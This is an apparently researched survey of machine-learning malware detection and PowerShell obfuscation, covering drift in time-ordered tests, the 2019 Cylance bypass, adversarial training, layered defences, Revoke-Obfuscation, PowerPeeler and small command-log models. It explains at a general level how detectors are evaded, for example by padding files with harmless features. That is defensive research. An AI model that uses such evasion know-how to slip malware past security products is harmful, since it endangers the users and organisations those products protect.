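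The classifier consists of 500 boosted decision trees, the kind of model that had worked best for Kolter and Maloof. It adds up the trees' outputs and converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. Other products use a neural network instead.

The developers then choose a threshold score. The test set contained 303,000 harmless files, so for a false-positive rate of 1%, the threshold is the score that 3,030 of them exceed. At that threshold the classifier detected 94.48% of the malicious files and missed about 16,700. Joyce and colleagues note that many uses need a false-positive rate below 0.1%. *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) set a similar classifier to a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which gave a threshold of 0.983, so a file with a score of 0.97 would pass as clean.

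### Random and time-ordered tests

Many researchers have tested malware classifiers on a random share of their collection, ignoring the files' dates. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured how much this inflates the results. They collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious, close to the estimated share among Android apps in general. They retested two published classifiers. DREBIN uses a weighted sum of features found in the app's files, while MaMaDroid models which functions call which others.

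The study reports F1 scores. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), so it is low if either is low.

| Training and test data | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Training on later apps, testing on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Malware and harmless apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

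Only the last row resembles real use. Over those two test years, DREBIN's average recall was 0.48, so it missed about half of the malware.

A random split into training and test sets gives the classifier information from the future because malware comes in families of related programs. Suppose a family first appears in June 2016 and has 100 variants. If researchers train on a random 90% of the collection, the training set will include about 90 of the variants, and the rest will test the classifier on a family it was trained on. A company that trained its classifier at the end of 2014 would have had none of the 100.

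A classifier can also learn the wrong distinction when the malware and the harmless apps come from different periods. If the harmless apps are newer, they may use Android functions that did not exist when the malware was written. The classifier can then score well by detecting how old an app is rather than whether it is malicious.

The proportion of malware mattered as much as the dates, because a high proportion can hide the effect of ageing. When Pendlebury and colleagues made 90% of the training and test apps malicious, MaMaDroid scored 0.97 on a random split and 0.96 on a time-ordered one. A detector that flagged every app in such a test would score 0.95, compared with 0.18 if only 10% of the apps were malicious.

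Retraining recovered part of the lost performance. When Pendlebury and colleagues labelled 1% of the new apps each month, 709 in total, and added them to the training set, DREBIN's average F1 rose from 0.58 to 0.71. Labelling all 71,988 new apps raised it to 0.82. They cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 files a day by hand. At that rate, labelling the 709 apps would take about nine days, but labelling all the new apps would take longer than the two years in which they appeared. MaMaDroid's average F1 reached only 0.68 even with every app labelled. An extended version of the study, *TESSERACT* (2024), warns that retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time.

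### Ageing over one year and over twelve

In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) extended time-ordered testing to 858,859 Android apps from 2013 to 2025. They trained classifiers on apps from 2013 and never updated them. Boosted trees using static features had an F1 of 0.92 on apps from 2014, 0.40 on those from 2016 and 2017, and 0.36 on those from 2018 onward. The later scores are averages, and results varied widely from year to year.

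The boosted trees could still rank apps to some extent, but their decisions no longer separated malicious apps from harmless ones well. A malicious app from 2018 or later outscored a harmless one about 84% of the time, compared with 98% in 2014. Adding features from running the app and from its function calls raised F1 for the later period to 0.48. Labelling 400 well-chosen apps every month and retraining raised it to 0.71 with static features alone, although a different adaptation method with the same number of labelled apps reached only 0.21.

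Windows classifiers degraded more slowly in the study by Saul and colleagues. Their boosted trees, trained on files first seen by September 2019, fell from an F1 of 0.975 to 0.91 after a year. The results for the two platforms are not directly comparable because the collections and the proportions of malware differed.

Saul and colleagues also separated malware families that were in the training data from new ones. In the first test month, the classifier missed 3.6% of malware from known families and 50% of malware from new families. New families had little effect on the overall miss rate at first because they made up only 3.4% of that month's malware. By the last month, they made up 15%. Known families had also changed by then, and the classifier missed 15% of their files.

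This pattern only roughly matches the difference between new instances and new transformations. A family label indicates what a program is related to, not how its author rewrote it, so a new family may reuse old techniques.

### A commercial product in 2019

In July 2019 Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of the Australian company Skylight Cyber showed they could make Cylance PROTECT, a neural-network product, accept malware as harmless. According to their account, quoted in SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, this worked on all ten of the most common malware programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a sample of 384.

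Other estimates were lower. The CERT Coordination Center, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, put the bypass's success rate at about 85% in its public warning, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), and added that Cylance found 50% in its own tests. The centre judged that an attacker would need little effort at either rate. At 50%, an attacker would need two attempts on average, if the attempts were independent.

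The general weakness was that harmless-looking features could outweigh malicious ones. A classifier might add points for suspicious features, subtract points for reassuring ones and flag any file that scores above five. It would flag a program with eight suspicious points. Adding reassuring features worth six points would lower the program's score to two and let it pass, even though it would do the same damage.

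Schultz and colleagues argued in 2001 that a classifier weighing evidence from the whole file would be harder to evade than a signature. The Cylance case shows a disadvantage of this approach. Harmless content can lower a classifier's score, but it does not stop a signature from matching elsewhere in the file.

BlackBerry (2019), which owned Cylance, disputed the researchers' description of the bypass as universal, saying that the technique defeated one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances. Within three days of Skylight's publication, the company had fixed the scoring on its servers and was preparing an update for customers' computers. It said it had added checks for manipulated features, changed the model to detect features with too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

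The CERT Coordination Center expected the fix to stop the published technique and make similar ones harder to find. But it thought the remaining features would almost certainly leave enough room for manipulation, and wrote, "we do not expect an easy solution". It based this on successful attacks against neural networks that recognise images, and said it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files would make such attacks harder.

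### Malware that every product missed

Collections of ordinary malware, such as AV-Comparatives' samples, mix drift with deliberate evasion. Saul and colleagues cite research finding that malware authors often check early versions of their programs on public scanning services.

Joyce and colleagues built a separate "challenge" set from malware that had escaped detection. They used VirusTotal, a service that runs about 70 antivirus products on submitted files. Over 64 weeks, they looked for files that no product flagged when they first appeared but at least five unrelated products flagged in a new scan 30 or more days later. They found 6,315 such files, about half of them 32-bit Windows programs. The set does not distinguish files designed to evade detection from files that were merely unusual.

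The EMBER2024 classifier also did poorly on these files, though it was not one of the products that had missed them. Joyce and colleagues measured the drop by average precision across all levels of recall, rather than by recall at a fixed threshold. Average precision fell from 0.997 on the ordinary test set to 0.572 on the challenge set combined with the harmless test files.

Part of that fall occurs because malware made up half of the ordinary test set but only 2% of the challenge test, and precision falls when the target is rarer. In another test, they combined the same harmless files with 2,709 malicious files from 75 families that were absent from the training data. Malware was even rarer in this test, at 0.9%, but average precision was 0.899. Rarity therefore cannot explain most of the drop on the challenge test, whose malware was harder to detect than malware from unfamiliar families.

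The challenge test was also harder by a measure that does not depend on rarity. A randomly chosen harmless file outscored a randomly chosen malicious one 0.3% of the time in the ordinary test and 4.6% of the time in the challenge test, about fifteen times as often. The 4.6% figure may understate the difficulty, because the classifier may have trained on files very similar to some challenge files. The challenge files came from all 64 weeks, including the training year, and Joyce and colleagues removed near-duplicates from the training set only if they dated from the same week.

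### Training on evasive examples

Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, tested whether adversarial training also protects a classifier against attacks whose evasive variants it had not been trained on. They used Windows malware from 2024 and a neural network that converts each file into an image. They retrained the network every month with 500 newly labelled files and tested it on the next month's malware.

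The table covers two kinds of attack. The numerical attack changes values in the image and assumes the attacker knows everything about the model. The file-rewriting attack changes the program itself, keeps it working, and uses only the scores the detector returns. The figures are averages over five test months and, where they apply, over false-positive rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%. For the numerical attack, the table reports the stronger of two versions. The attack figures include only malware that every version of the detector caught before the attack.

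| Evasive examples in training | Numerical attack succeeds | File-rewriting attack succeeds | Recall on unaltered malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| Numerical changes | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% |
| Rewritten recent malware | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |
| Rewritten older and recent malware | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% |

Each kind of training helped against the attack it used. Training on rewritten files gave no protection against the numerical attack, and training on numerical changes gave no consistent protection against rewritten files. In the second case, the fall from 12.9% to 10.2% is small compared with the differences between months, and other versions of the numerical training did slightly worse than no training.

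Training a detector on one attack did not always protect it even against a stronger form of the same attack. One detector trained on small numerical changes missed 3.2% of malware with changes of that size, but 75.9% when the changes were four times as large.

Adding rewritten versions of recent malware hardly affected ordinary recall, but adding rewritten versions of older malware as well cut it by more than half. It also increased the computing time for each monthly update from about 15 minutes to 18 hours. Rewriting only the recent malware was clearly the better choice for this detector, because including the older malware reduced successful attacks by only about two percentage points.

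The 100% success of the numerical attack overstates the practical danger, because an altered image may not correspond to a working program and few attackers know a commercial model completely. The 12.9% figure for file rewriting is more realistic for this detector, but not for classifiers in general. When Li and colleagues ran the same attack against another neural network that reads the file's bytes directly, it succeeded more than 90% of the time. The CERT Coordination Center lacked this kind of evidence in 2019. The result shows that the need to keep a program working does not by itself protect a classifier.

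More encouragingly, *REPLICANT* (2026) reports that adversarial training made classifiers more robust both to the attack used in training and to an attacker they had not encountered. Training reduced performance on ordinary malware at first, but most of the classifiers then held up slightly better as the malware changed. The study attributes the wider protection to the diversity of the evasive examples. Varied training examples had also improved Trizna and colleagues' command classifier. The two studies of adversarial training may have reached different results because diverse examples can cover many changes of one general kind, while Li and colleagues tested protection across two very different kinds.

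Certified robustness offers a stronger but narrower guarantee, a mathematical proof that no change within a stated limit, such as a certain number of altered bytes, will change the classifier's decision. The proof does not cover changes beyond that limit, and a program's author can often alter much of the file without affecting what the program does.

### Why products kept several layers

Ashkenazy and Zini concluded that antivirus products should use machine learning mainly for unknown files and check its decisions with older techniques. They admitted that this would give up some of what had made classifiers attractive, such as infrequent updates and low computing requirements. The CERT Coordination Center likewise advised developers to keep signatures and rules alongside machine learning.

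Each method covers some weaknesses of the others. Signatures, for example, are quick to issue. Ashkenazy pointed out that properly correcting the bias in Cylance's model would take much more work than issuing a signature, because it meant choosing new features, then retraining and retesting the model.

Behaviour monitoring depends less on how a program is written. Saul and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro, a general-purpose language model from Google, sandbox reports on 4,307 malicious programs. A sandbox is an isolated computer in which software records what a program does. The model wrote 13,998 detection rules, and the researchers kept the 8,648 that worked properly and raised no false alarms on 7,006 harmless programs.

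These rules held up better on newer malware than the static classifier did. In the first test month, rules backed by the language model missed 24% of malware from new families, while the classifier missed 50%. The classifier gave a score of only 0.36 to one malicious program from a family that appeared after training, but several rules matched the program because it behaved like older malware.

The rules failed mostly when the sandbox report contained little information, which can happen when malware detects the sandbox and does nothing suspicious, or when a program crashes. A static classifier can still examine the whole file in these cases, so Saul and colleagues combined the classifier, the rules and the language model's judgement in a majority vote.

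| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Static classifier | 93.6% | 0.10% |
| Static classifier with monthly retraining | 95.8% | 0.08% |
| Behaviour rules with language model | 93.6% | 0.24% |
| Combination of all three | 96.4% | 0.03% |

The combination used no new labels, yet did better than the classifier retrained monthly. Because the malware collection was several years old, the language model may have seen information about it during training. To check, Saul and colleagues wrote new rules from malware first seen in 2026 and tested them on 589 other samples from that year. Recall was 93.9%, close to the 94.2% that the rules alone had achieved on the older collection, which makes memorisation an unlikely explanation. The test does not show whether the rules become less accurate over time, because the training and test samples came from the same period, and it does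 not measure false alarms on new harmless software.

Reputation is what a company already knows about a file, such as who signed it and how many customers have it. It can prevent false alarms on programs that behave oddly for good reasons. In one example from Saul and colleagues, the language model judged a harmless program malicious partly because it changed the computer's internet proxy settings. The program had a valid digital signature, and 2.3% of the harmless programs in the training data changed the same settings. On its own, the language model wrongly flagged 8.8% of harmless programs, which is far too many for a product.

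Layers of detection add less protection if they miss the same malware. If each of 70 products independently missed half of all new malware, the chance of all 70 missing a given file would be about 1 in 10^21, yet Joyce and colleagues found thousands of such files. Products often share data or detection engines, and a malware author can test a program against all of them and keep changing it until none detects it.

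Different layers can also depend on one vulnerable component. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) examined Gmail's malware scanner and found that its security depended partly on a single neural network that identifies file types. The researchers could mislead this network with files designed against other models. Fairly simple defences made it 75% more robust, even against an attacker with a lot of computing power.

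Processing time affects how companies arrange the layers. A sandbox may need five minutes or more for each file, so Saul and colleagues expect a real product to use faster methods for the easy cases. Even perfect file checks cannot detect living off the land, so behaviour monitoring on the customer's computer remains necessary.

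## PowerShell obfuscation and its detectors, 2016–2024

Attackers who rely on software already installed on a system often use PowerShell, which can download code and run it from memory. The same PowerShell command can be written in many ways, and from 2016 public tools could rewrite commands automatically. By then, Microsoft had given antivirus products access to scripts as they ran. Researchers later trained classifiers to recognise obfuscated scripts or malicious commands. The classifiers for obfuscation were right at least 96% of the time on scripts held back from training, but the same few tools had produced most of the obfuscated scripts in both the training and test sets.

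### A language with many spellings

PowerShell treats upper- and lower-case letters alike, accepts short names for many commands and ignores certain characters inside them. Its Invoke-Expression command runs text as code, so a script can store its real contents in pieces or in encoded form, then rebuild and execute them as it runs. *PowerPeeler* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists 18 well-known obfuscation methods. Four change how single words look, five break up or rearrange strings, eight encode, compress or encrypt text, and one moves code into a custom function.

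Bohannon and Holmes, in *Revoke-Obfuscation*, describe a signature for a common early step in an attack, in which PowerShell downloads more code and runs it. The signature requires four terms, including Invoke-Expression, to occur together. PowerShell has alternatives for all four, and rewriting any one of them prevents a match. Polygraph's conjunction signatures for worms had the same form, but a worm's author could not change the strings that the exploit needed. Requiring fewer terms would flag harmless scripts, which often use Invoke-Expression too.

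Antivirus companies first tried to undo obfuscation with rules. According to Microsoft's *How the Antimalware Scan Interface (AMSI) helps you defend against malware*, when malware authors split up their strings, companies made their engines emulate joining them. When malware authors switched to Base64, companies added Base64 decoding to most engines. Malware authors then used simple ciphers, which the engines generally did not emulate. Companies responded with signatures for the obfuscation itself, and these came to make up the vast majority of signatures for script malware. But some obfuscation is so slight that a signature for it would also match many harmless scripts.

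On 25 September 2016, Daniel Bohannon, an incident responder, presented a tool called Invoke-Obfuscation at the security conference DerbyCon. The conference's announcement, *Invoke-Obfuscation* (2016), promised a dozen previously unseen techniques. Like the Mutation Engine of 1992, the tool let people disguise their code without knowing how to write the obfuscation themselves. Bohannon and Holmes report that output from Invoke-Obfuscation and another tool, ISE Steroids, soon appeared in real malware. Defenders also ran the tools to generate training data, as the developers of language models for command logs did later.

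### Scanning code just before it runs

The command line in the Windows log does not always contain the code that PowerShell runs. The Kovter Trojan, for example, stored its script in an environment variable, so the logged command contained only the variable's name.

In June 2015, Microsoft's *Advances in scripting security and protection in Windows 10 and PowerShell v5* introduced the Antimalware Scan Interface (AMSI), which connects programs that run scripts to the antivirus product on the same computer. Before PowerShell runs a block of code, it sends the text of the block through AMSI, and the antivirus product returns a verdict. A related setting, script block logging, writes the code to a log as event 4104.

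When a script contains an encoded command, AMSI first receives the script as written, with the command still encoded. The script then decodes the command and passes it to Invoke-Expression. AMSI now receives the plain command, which an ordinary signature can match. Microsoft demonstrated this with an enciphered test script typed at the prompt, so there was no file to scan. Its antivirus product detected the script with the standard signature for the test.

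Few other places in the system give security software this much visibility. *Defensive Technology* (text/plain, 2024) points out that most security software either watches files and processes at a low level, where it lacks context, or scans downloaded files, whose contents are still obfuscated.

AMSI works on the same principle as generic decryption, in which an emulator ran a virus until it had decrypted itself. Because AMSI relies on the real interpreter, antivirus companies don't have to emulate the language or decide when to stop the emulation. But the outer layers of the script have already run on the user's computer by the time the scanner receives the inner ones.

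Some rewriting also survives until the scan. Microsoft's statement that a script must eventually supply "plain, un-obfuscated code" to the engine is true only of layers that the script decodes and then runs as code. Li and colleagues explain that PowerShell sends AMSI the text of a block, not the values it will compute. If a block joins "hel" and "lo" and then prints the result, AMSI receives the two halves, and a signature for "hello" does not match. Odd capitals and alternative command names in the innermost layer also remain unchanged.

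### Counting characters

Bohannon and Lee Holmes, who worked at Microsoft, thought a detector could look for obfuscation in general, since heavily obfuscated code looks nothing like ordinary code. An analyst could then find out what a flagged script was for.

Holmes had begun with the frequency of letters. In a small experiment, the four commonest letters made up at least 35% of each ordinary script but only 24% of a script whose variables had random names. A fuller version compares all the characters, using a measure called cosine similarity. For two lists of frequencies a and b, it is

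(a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (|a| |b|),

where |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares in a. Two lists with the same proportions score 1. In an invented alphabet of e, t and the plus sign, suppose that ordinary scripts average five e's and four t's for every plus sign. A script with frequencies of 4, 4 and 2 has a similarity of 0.98 to that average, and one with 2, 2 and 6 has a similarity of 0.56. Holmes suggested investigating real scripts that scored below 0.8.

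To measure how well this worked, Bohannon and Holmes downloaded a larger set of about 408,000 scripts, nearly all from the code-sharing site GitHub, and reviewed some 7,000 by hand. They added 383 entries from a contest for deceptive PowerShell code and generated another 4,188 scripts by running three obfuscation tools on scripts from the collection. They ended up with 5,674 scripts labelled clean and 5,590 labelled obfuscated.

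On these scripts the character method had a precision of 89% but a recall of only 37%. It was also easy to defeat, since adding harmless text to a script could bring its character frequencies back to normal.

### Features from the syntax tree

PowerShell's own parser describes a script better than character frequencies do. It produces a syntax tree, which represents the code's structure. For the command `Write-Host "hello"`, the tree has a command with two branches, the command's name and one string. If someone splits the greeting into two strings joined by a plus sign, the second branch becomes an addition with two strings below it. Adding a comment changes the character frequencies but not the tree.

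Bohannon and Holmes calculated 4,098 features for each script. Some counted the types of node in the tree and the operators in the code. Others described the text inside each type of node, such as its length, entropy, use of capitals and proportion of spaces. The classifier was a logistic regression, a weighted sum of much the same form as IBM's network for boot sectors. With features x and weights w, it is:

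z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₀₉₈x₄₀₉₈

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here b is a constant, and p is the estimated probability that the script is obfuscated.

They fitted the weights by gradient descent, which corrects them a little after each error. In the standard version, each weight changes by r(y − p)x, where r is a small fixed rate, y is 1 for an obfuscated script and 0 for a clean one, p is the classifier's probability that the script is obfuscated, and x is the feature's value. If r is 0.1 and the classifier gives an obfuscated script a probability of 0.2, the weight of a feature with a value of 5 rises by 0.1 × 0.8 × 5 = 0.4, and the weight of a feature with a value of 0 doesn't change.

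Bohannon and Holmes trained the classifier on a random 80% of the labelled scripts and tested it on the other 20%. It had an accuracy of 96% and an F1 of 95%, with about a tenth of the character method's misses and half its false positives. Those ratios allow a rough comparison:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character frequency | 89% | 37% | 52% |
| Syntax-tree features | About 97% | About 94% | 95% |

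The same ratios imply a false-positive rate of about 2%. Half of the labelled scripts were obfuscated, but if only one in a thousand were, about 4% of alerts would be correct. The published tool, also called Revoke-Obfuscation, lets users exempt scripts they already know, which removes many repeated false alarms. Investigators at Bohannon's company, Mandiant, used it in many cases. A higher error rate may be acceptable during an investigation, so Bohannon and Holmes trained a second version to flag anything unusual. It found nearly 90% of unusual scripts, with a false-positive rate of 5%.

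### An obfuscator absent from the training data

Syntax-tree features should work on the output of unfamiliar tools because an obfuscated script, however it is disguised, must usually contain code to rebuild the original. This tends to produce many operators, short strings and strange names, which the features measure directly. *AST-Based Deep Learning for Detecting Malicious PowerShell* (2018) made a related argument for learning from the tree, speculating that models of the text might overlook structure.

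The classifier may miss obfuscation by new tools because of how its weights are fitted. Training never corrects the weight of a feature that is zero in every training script. If a new tool left its traces mainly in such features, those traces would not affect the classifier's output. About 30% of the weights in the published model were zero.

The 2017 test could not settle whether the classifier would detect new transformations. About three quarters of the obfuscated scripts came from three tools, two of them written by Bohannon, and the random split put output from the same tools in both the training and test sets. The test scripts were therefore mostly new instances or new combinations of transformations already in the training set. The contest entries were more varied, but they were few and were also split at random. Black Hat USA's *Revoke-Obfuscation* (2017), the announcement of the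 talk at which the tool appeared, said that the tool detected every technique in Invoke-Obfuscation, including two released that day. This may be some evidence about new transformations, but the announcement gave no figures for those two techniques. Training on two of the tools and testing on the third would have been a more direct test.

Syntax features also lose much of their value if the syntax tree contains only the wrapper around an encoded script. *SCORE* (2024) reports that its detector of malicious scripts classified 12 of 17 encoded PowerShell samples correctly, and warns that the detector could treat a heavily obfuscated script as a single token. This matters less for detecting obfuscation, because a very long encoded string is itself a strong sign of it.

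### The same scripts five years later

In SpecterOps' *Learning Machine Learning Part 1* (2022), security researcher Will Schroeder re-examined the labelled data. He reviewed about 10,000 scripts by hand, removed duplicates, files in other programming languages and files that were not code, and corrected labels. He left out the contest entries because Bohannon and Holmes had not published them. He also ran Invoke-Obfuscation on about 100 functions from security tools, which gave him more than 1,000 new samples.

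Schroeder counted 4,998 features, not the 4,098 in the original paper, and found that 1,549 of them had the same value in every script. He kept the 446 most useful features and trained three kinds of model on them.

| Model | Accuracy | Errors in 2,941 test scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Original Revoke-Obfuscation | 96.9% | 91 |
| New logistic regression | 97.9% | 63 |
| Boosted trees | 98.7% | 39 |
| Neural network | 98.4% | 47 |

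The original model did well given how flawed its training data was, though some of the test scripts were probably in that data. The new logistic regression cut false positives from 51 to 13 but increased misses from 40 to 50. The boosted trees made only eight fewer errors than the neural network, which is too small a difference to say which is better.

All of these figures again come from a random split, and the new samples came from a tool already in the data. Schroeder warned that discarding features might hurt detection if somebody built an obfuscator that worked differently from Invoke-Obfuscation, because features that were useless on the old data could matter on the new. He attacked his three models in follow-up posts, including SpecterOps' *Learning Machine Learning Part 3* (2022), and found that all three models could be evaded.

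### Classifying commands as malicious

Hendler, Kels and Rubin (2018), in *Detecting Malicious PowerShell Commands using Deep Neural Networks*, took on the other task, recognising malicious commands whether or not they were obfuscated. Of their 66,388 distinct commands, 60,098 were clean and came from Microsoft's corporate network. They collected 5,819 malicious commands for training by running known malware in a sandbox, and for the final test they used another 471 that Microsoft's security experts had contributed.

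They first normalised the commands by decoding those that used PowerShell's built-in Base64 option, replacing every digit with an asterisk and reducing each run of spaces to one. They also removed any command that differed from another only in these details or in capitalisation, so that near-copies could not appear in both training and test data.

The best single neural network built by Hendler and colleagues took up to 1,024 characters of a command as input and converted each character into a column of 62 numbers. One number identified the character, and another was 1 if it was a capital letter. The first layer had 128 filters, which moved along the command and each responded to a learned pattern of three characters. Later layers combined the responses into a score. Hendler and colleagues compared this network with several other models, including a logistic regression on character 3-grams.

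| Detector | Cross-validation recall | Test recall, 1 false positive in 1,000 | Test recall, 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character network | 96% | 76% | 65% |
| 3-grams | 98% | 83% | 66% |
| Both combined | – | 89% | 72% |

The cross-validation column also uses a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000. The last column is imprecise because it allows only about one false alarm among the 12,004 clean test commands.

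Recall fell by 15 percentage points for the 3-gram model and 20 for the network when the malicious test commands came from a different source than the training commands. Hendler and colleagues suggest that some of the test commands came from malware with no commands in the training set. The test therefore measured the effects of drift and differences in how the commands were collected, not deliberate evasion.

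The combined detector took the higher of the two scores if either was at least 0.99, and their average otherwise. It caught 42 commands that the 3-gram model had missed, with four new false alarms. In 15 of those 42, a website address contained alternating digits and letters, a pattern malware often generates at random. After normalisation, such an address contains sequences like \*a\* and \*k\*. The 3-gram model treats these as unrelated features, and any given one may be missing from its training data. A single filter in the network can match any character between two asterisks, which let the network learn a general pattern that a list of fragments could not express.

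Capitalisation also helped the network. Without the number that marked capital letters, its recall at a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 fell from 65% to 49%. But signs of obfuscation did not reliably indicate malice. PowerShell's encoding option appeared in 1,655 of the clean commands, almost 3% of them, and in one of the combined detector's seven false alarms.

### Recovering the script by running it

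None of these classifiers reconstructs the original script. Several programs were built to do so, mostly by recognising familiar obfuscation patterns and applying a rule to each. PowerPeeler, built by Ruijie Li and colleagues (not the Li who tested adversarial training on Windows malware), runs the script in a modified copy of PowerShell and records what it computes. The process has four steps.

1. PowerPeeler parses the script into a syntax tree and marks the parts that compute a value.
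2. As PowerShell turns the tree into instructions, PowerPeeler keeps track of which instruction came from which part.
3. It runs the script and records the result of each instruction.
4. It replaces each marked part with its result and writes out the simplified script.

In the earlier example, PowerShell adds "hel" and "lo", and PowerPeeler replaces the addition with the result, "hello". This lets PowerPeeler recover the values that AMSI does not receive. It needs no rule for joining strings or for any other obfuscation method, because PowerShell evaluates the code. The rule-based tools depend on a list of known transformations, much as SAFE depended on its dictionary of equivalent instructions.

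Li and colleagues took 100 plain scripts, half of them malicious, and obfuscated each two or three times with an extended version of Invoke-Obfuscation. They then checked by hand whether each tool had recovered the original.

| Tool | Scripts recovered correctly |
|---|---|
| PowerPeeler | 95 |
| Invoke-Deobfuscation | 46 |
| GPT-4 | 17 |
| Light-Weight-Deobfuscation | 15 |
| PowerDecode | 4 |
| PSDecode | 2 |
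| PowerDrive | 0 |

GPT-4, then the strongest publicly available language model, handled simple changes to words but not several layers of obfuscation. It had to infer what the code would do from the text, and it sometimes left out parts of long scripts.

Li and colleagues say that PowerPeeler can also handle unknown methods. This is plausible because the tool follows the interpreter rather than the list of 18 methods, but all the transformations in this test came from that list.

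They also tested the tools on obfuscated malware from 2023. PowerPeeler produced valid output for 374 of 381 command lines within two minutes, and 99.7% of these outputs made the same important system calls as the originals. Only 26 internet addresses, file paths and similar details were visible in the original command lines, compared with 433 in PowerPeeler's output and 308 in GPT-4's. PowerPeeler did less well on longer scripts. It produced valid output for 3,421 of 4,264 script files, and 97.1% of those outputs behaved like the originals, so it succeeded on about 78% of the files.

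Recovering an obfuscated script can let an existing signature work again, though it does not establish whether the script is malicious. Li and colleagues made ten obfuscated versions of a malicious script that Microsoft Defender already detected. Defender blocked none of them in ordinary PowerShell, but with the same signatures it blocked all ten when PowerPeeler sent the computed values through AMSI. The test is small because it used only one original script, but it isolates the effect of normalisation better than most.

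### What execution does not reach

PowerPeeler deobfuscates only code that runs. If a script checks for a particular date or computer and the check fails, the code that depends on it stays obfuscated. Li and colleagues partly made up for this by passing PowerPeeler's output to Invoke-Deobfuscation, which can work on code that has not run. On 2,346 scripts that both tools could process, the combination found 12% more addresses and similar details than PowerPeeler alone.

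PowerPeeler also cannot decrypt a script if the key must come from elsewhere, or run a script that is broken or incomplete. It uses PowerShell 7, but many Windows computers still have version 5, which occasionally gives different results for the same code. Antivirus emulators had the same problem with differences between Intel processors. To avoid endless loops, another old problem, PowerPeeler exits a loop if nothing has changed after ten iterations.

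More recent work still uses both classifiers and normalisers. *AI-Generated PowerShell Malware* (2026) measured the obfuscation in its samples with Revoke-Obfuscation, a classifier released nine years earlier. It flagged some patterns that PowerDecode, a normaliser, could not undo.

Other researchers have tested whether language models can extract addresses and similar details directly from obfuscated code. *SCRIPTIOC-BENCH* (2026) tests this on malicious scripts in three languages. It cites an earlier study of PowerShell from one malware campaign, in which the best model correctly extracted 69.6% of web addresses and 88.8% of domain names. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for IoC Recovery under Adversarial Code Obfuscation* (2026), most models performed well on Base64, renamed variables and added code that had no effect, but recovered essentially nothing from encrypted code. PowerPeeler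 can handle encrypted scripts that contain their own key, because these scripts decrypt themselves as they run.

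## Small language models trained on command logs, 2024–2026

Revoke-Obfuscation relied on PowerShell's own parser, so it could not examine the other commands in a company's logs. From 2024, researchers trained small language models that treat any command as text. These models have a few million to about a hundred million weights, compared with billions in a general-purpose model, and the smallest are fast enough to check every command. The models detected nearly all obfuscated or malicious commands in tests that resembled their training data. They were much worse at detecting altered commands, unless the developers had included such commands in the training examples.

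### Learning the language of command logs

Outrata and colleagues at Cisco collected about 350 million distinct log entries over 20 days from roughly 1,000 private networks. The entries recorded runs of five Windows programs that attackers often misuse, including PowerShell and cmd.

The developers first used placeholders to replace details that do not matter for obfuscation, such as dates, numbers and internet addresses. An obfuscated address would not match the replacement rule, so its odd text stayed in the command.

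Next they trained a tokenizer on 300 million entries. A tokenizer splits text into tokens, strings from a fixed vocabulary, and the language model receives a number for each one. Training the tokenizer gives frequent strings their own tokens, while rare strings are split into shorter pieces. Cisco's tokenizer had 20,000 tokens and kept names such as cmd.exe and System32 whole, while a standard English tokenizer broke them into fragments.

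The model then learned what ordinary commands look like, in a stage called pre-training that needs no labels. Cisco used a method named ELECTRA, which trains two models together on 40 million entries:

1. The software hides some of the tokens in a command.
2. The first model, the generator, fills each gap with a likely token.
3. The second model, the discriminator, judges for every token whether it is original or replaced.

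If a log contains `cmd.exe /c whoami`, the generator might replace `whoami` with `hostname`, and the discriminator should mark that token as replaced. As the generator improves, its replacements become harder to spot. Cisco chose this method partly because looking for tokens that do not belong resembles looking for obfuscation. After pre-training, the developers discarded the generator and kept the discriminator, which had 4.3 million weights. Versions with 6 and 9 million weights were better at the pre-training task but little or no better at detecting obfuscation.

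### Fine-tuning on tool output

Fine-tuning, the last stage, turned the discriminator into a classifier. The labelled data contained 540,000 randomly chosen log entries treated as harmless, 52,500 commands that Cisco had obfuscated with two public tools, and 1,500 real obfuscated commands. The tools supplied 97% of the obfuscated examples. Cisco used 12 settings of the PowerShell tool and 7 of the cmd tool equally, so each setting contributed about 2,800 examples, more than all the real obfuscated commands combined.

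Harmless commands outnumbered obfuscated ones by ten to one, and at more than thirty to one the model tended to call everything harmless. Cisco also used focal loss, a formula for the size of each correction during training. If p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label, the loss is

−(1 − p)^γ log p,

where γ is a number that the developers choose. With γ = 0 this is the standard loss. With γ = 2, an easy example with p = 0.9 keeps only 1% of its standard loss, while a hard one with p = 0.1 keeps 81%. The many easy harmless commands therefore have less influence on the weights.

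Cisco held back a quarter of the labelled data for testing. It reported a recall of 99.9%, which would mean 11 misses among 12,846 obfuscated commands. But its listed precision for harmless commands implies 168 misses and a recall of 98.7%. Either result is excellent, but the test commands came from the same 19 settings and the same set of real samples as the training commands.

The real samples included techniques that neither tool could produce, such as extra white space in cmd commands. Recall was slightly lower for some of these, which Cisco attributes to the small number of examples.

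### From 769 alerts to 91

The model raised 4 or 5 false alarms on about 130,000 harmless test commands, or roughly one in 30,000. On 24 million live commands it raised 583, or one in 41,000, so its false-positive rate was no worse in live use. Its precision for malicious obfuscation was only 5% because maliciously obfuscated commands are rare.

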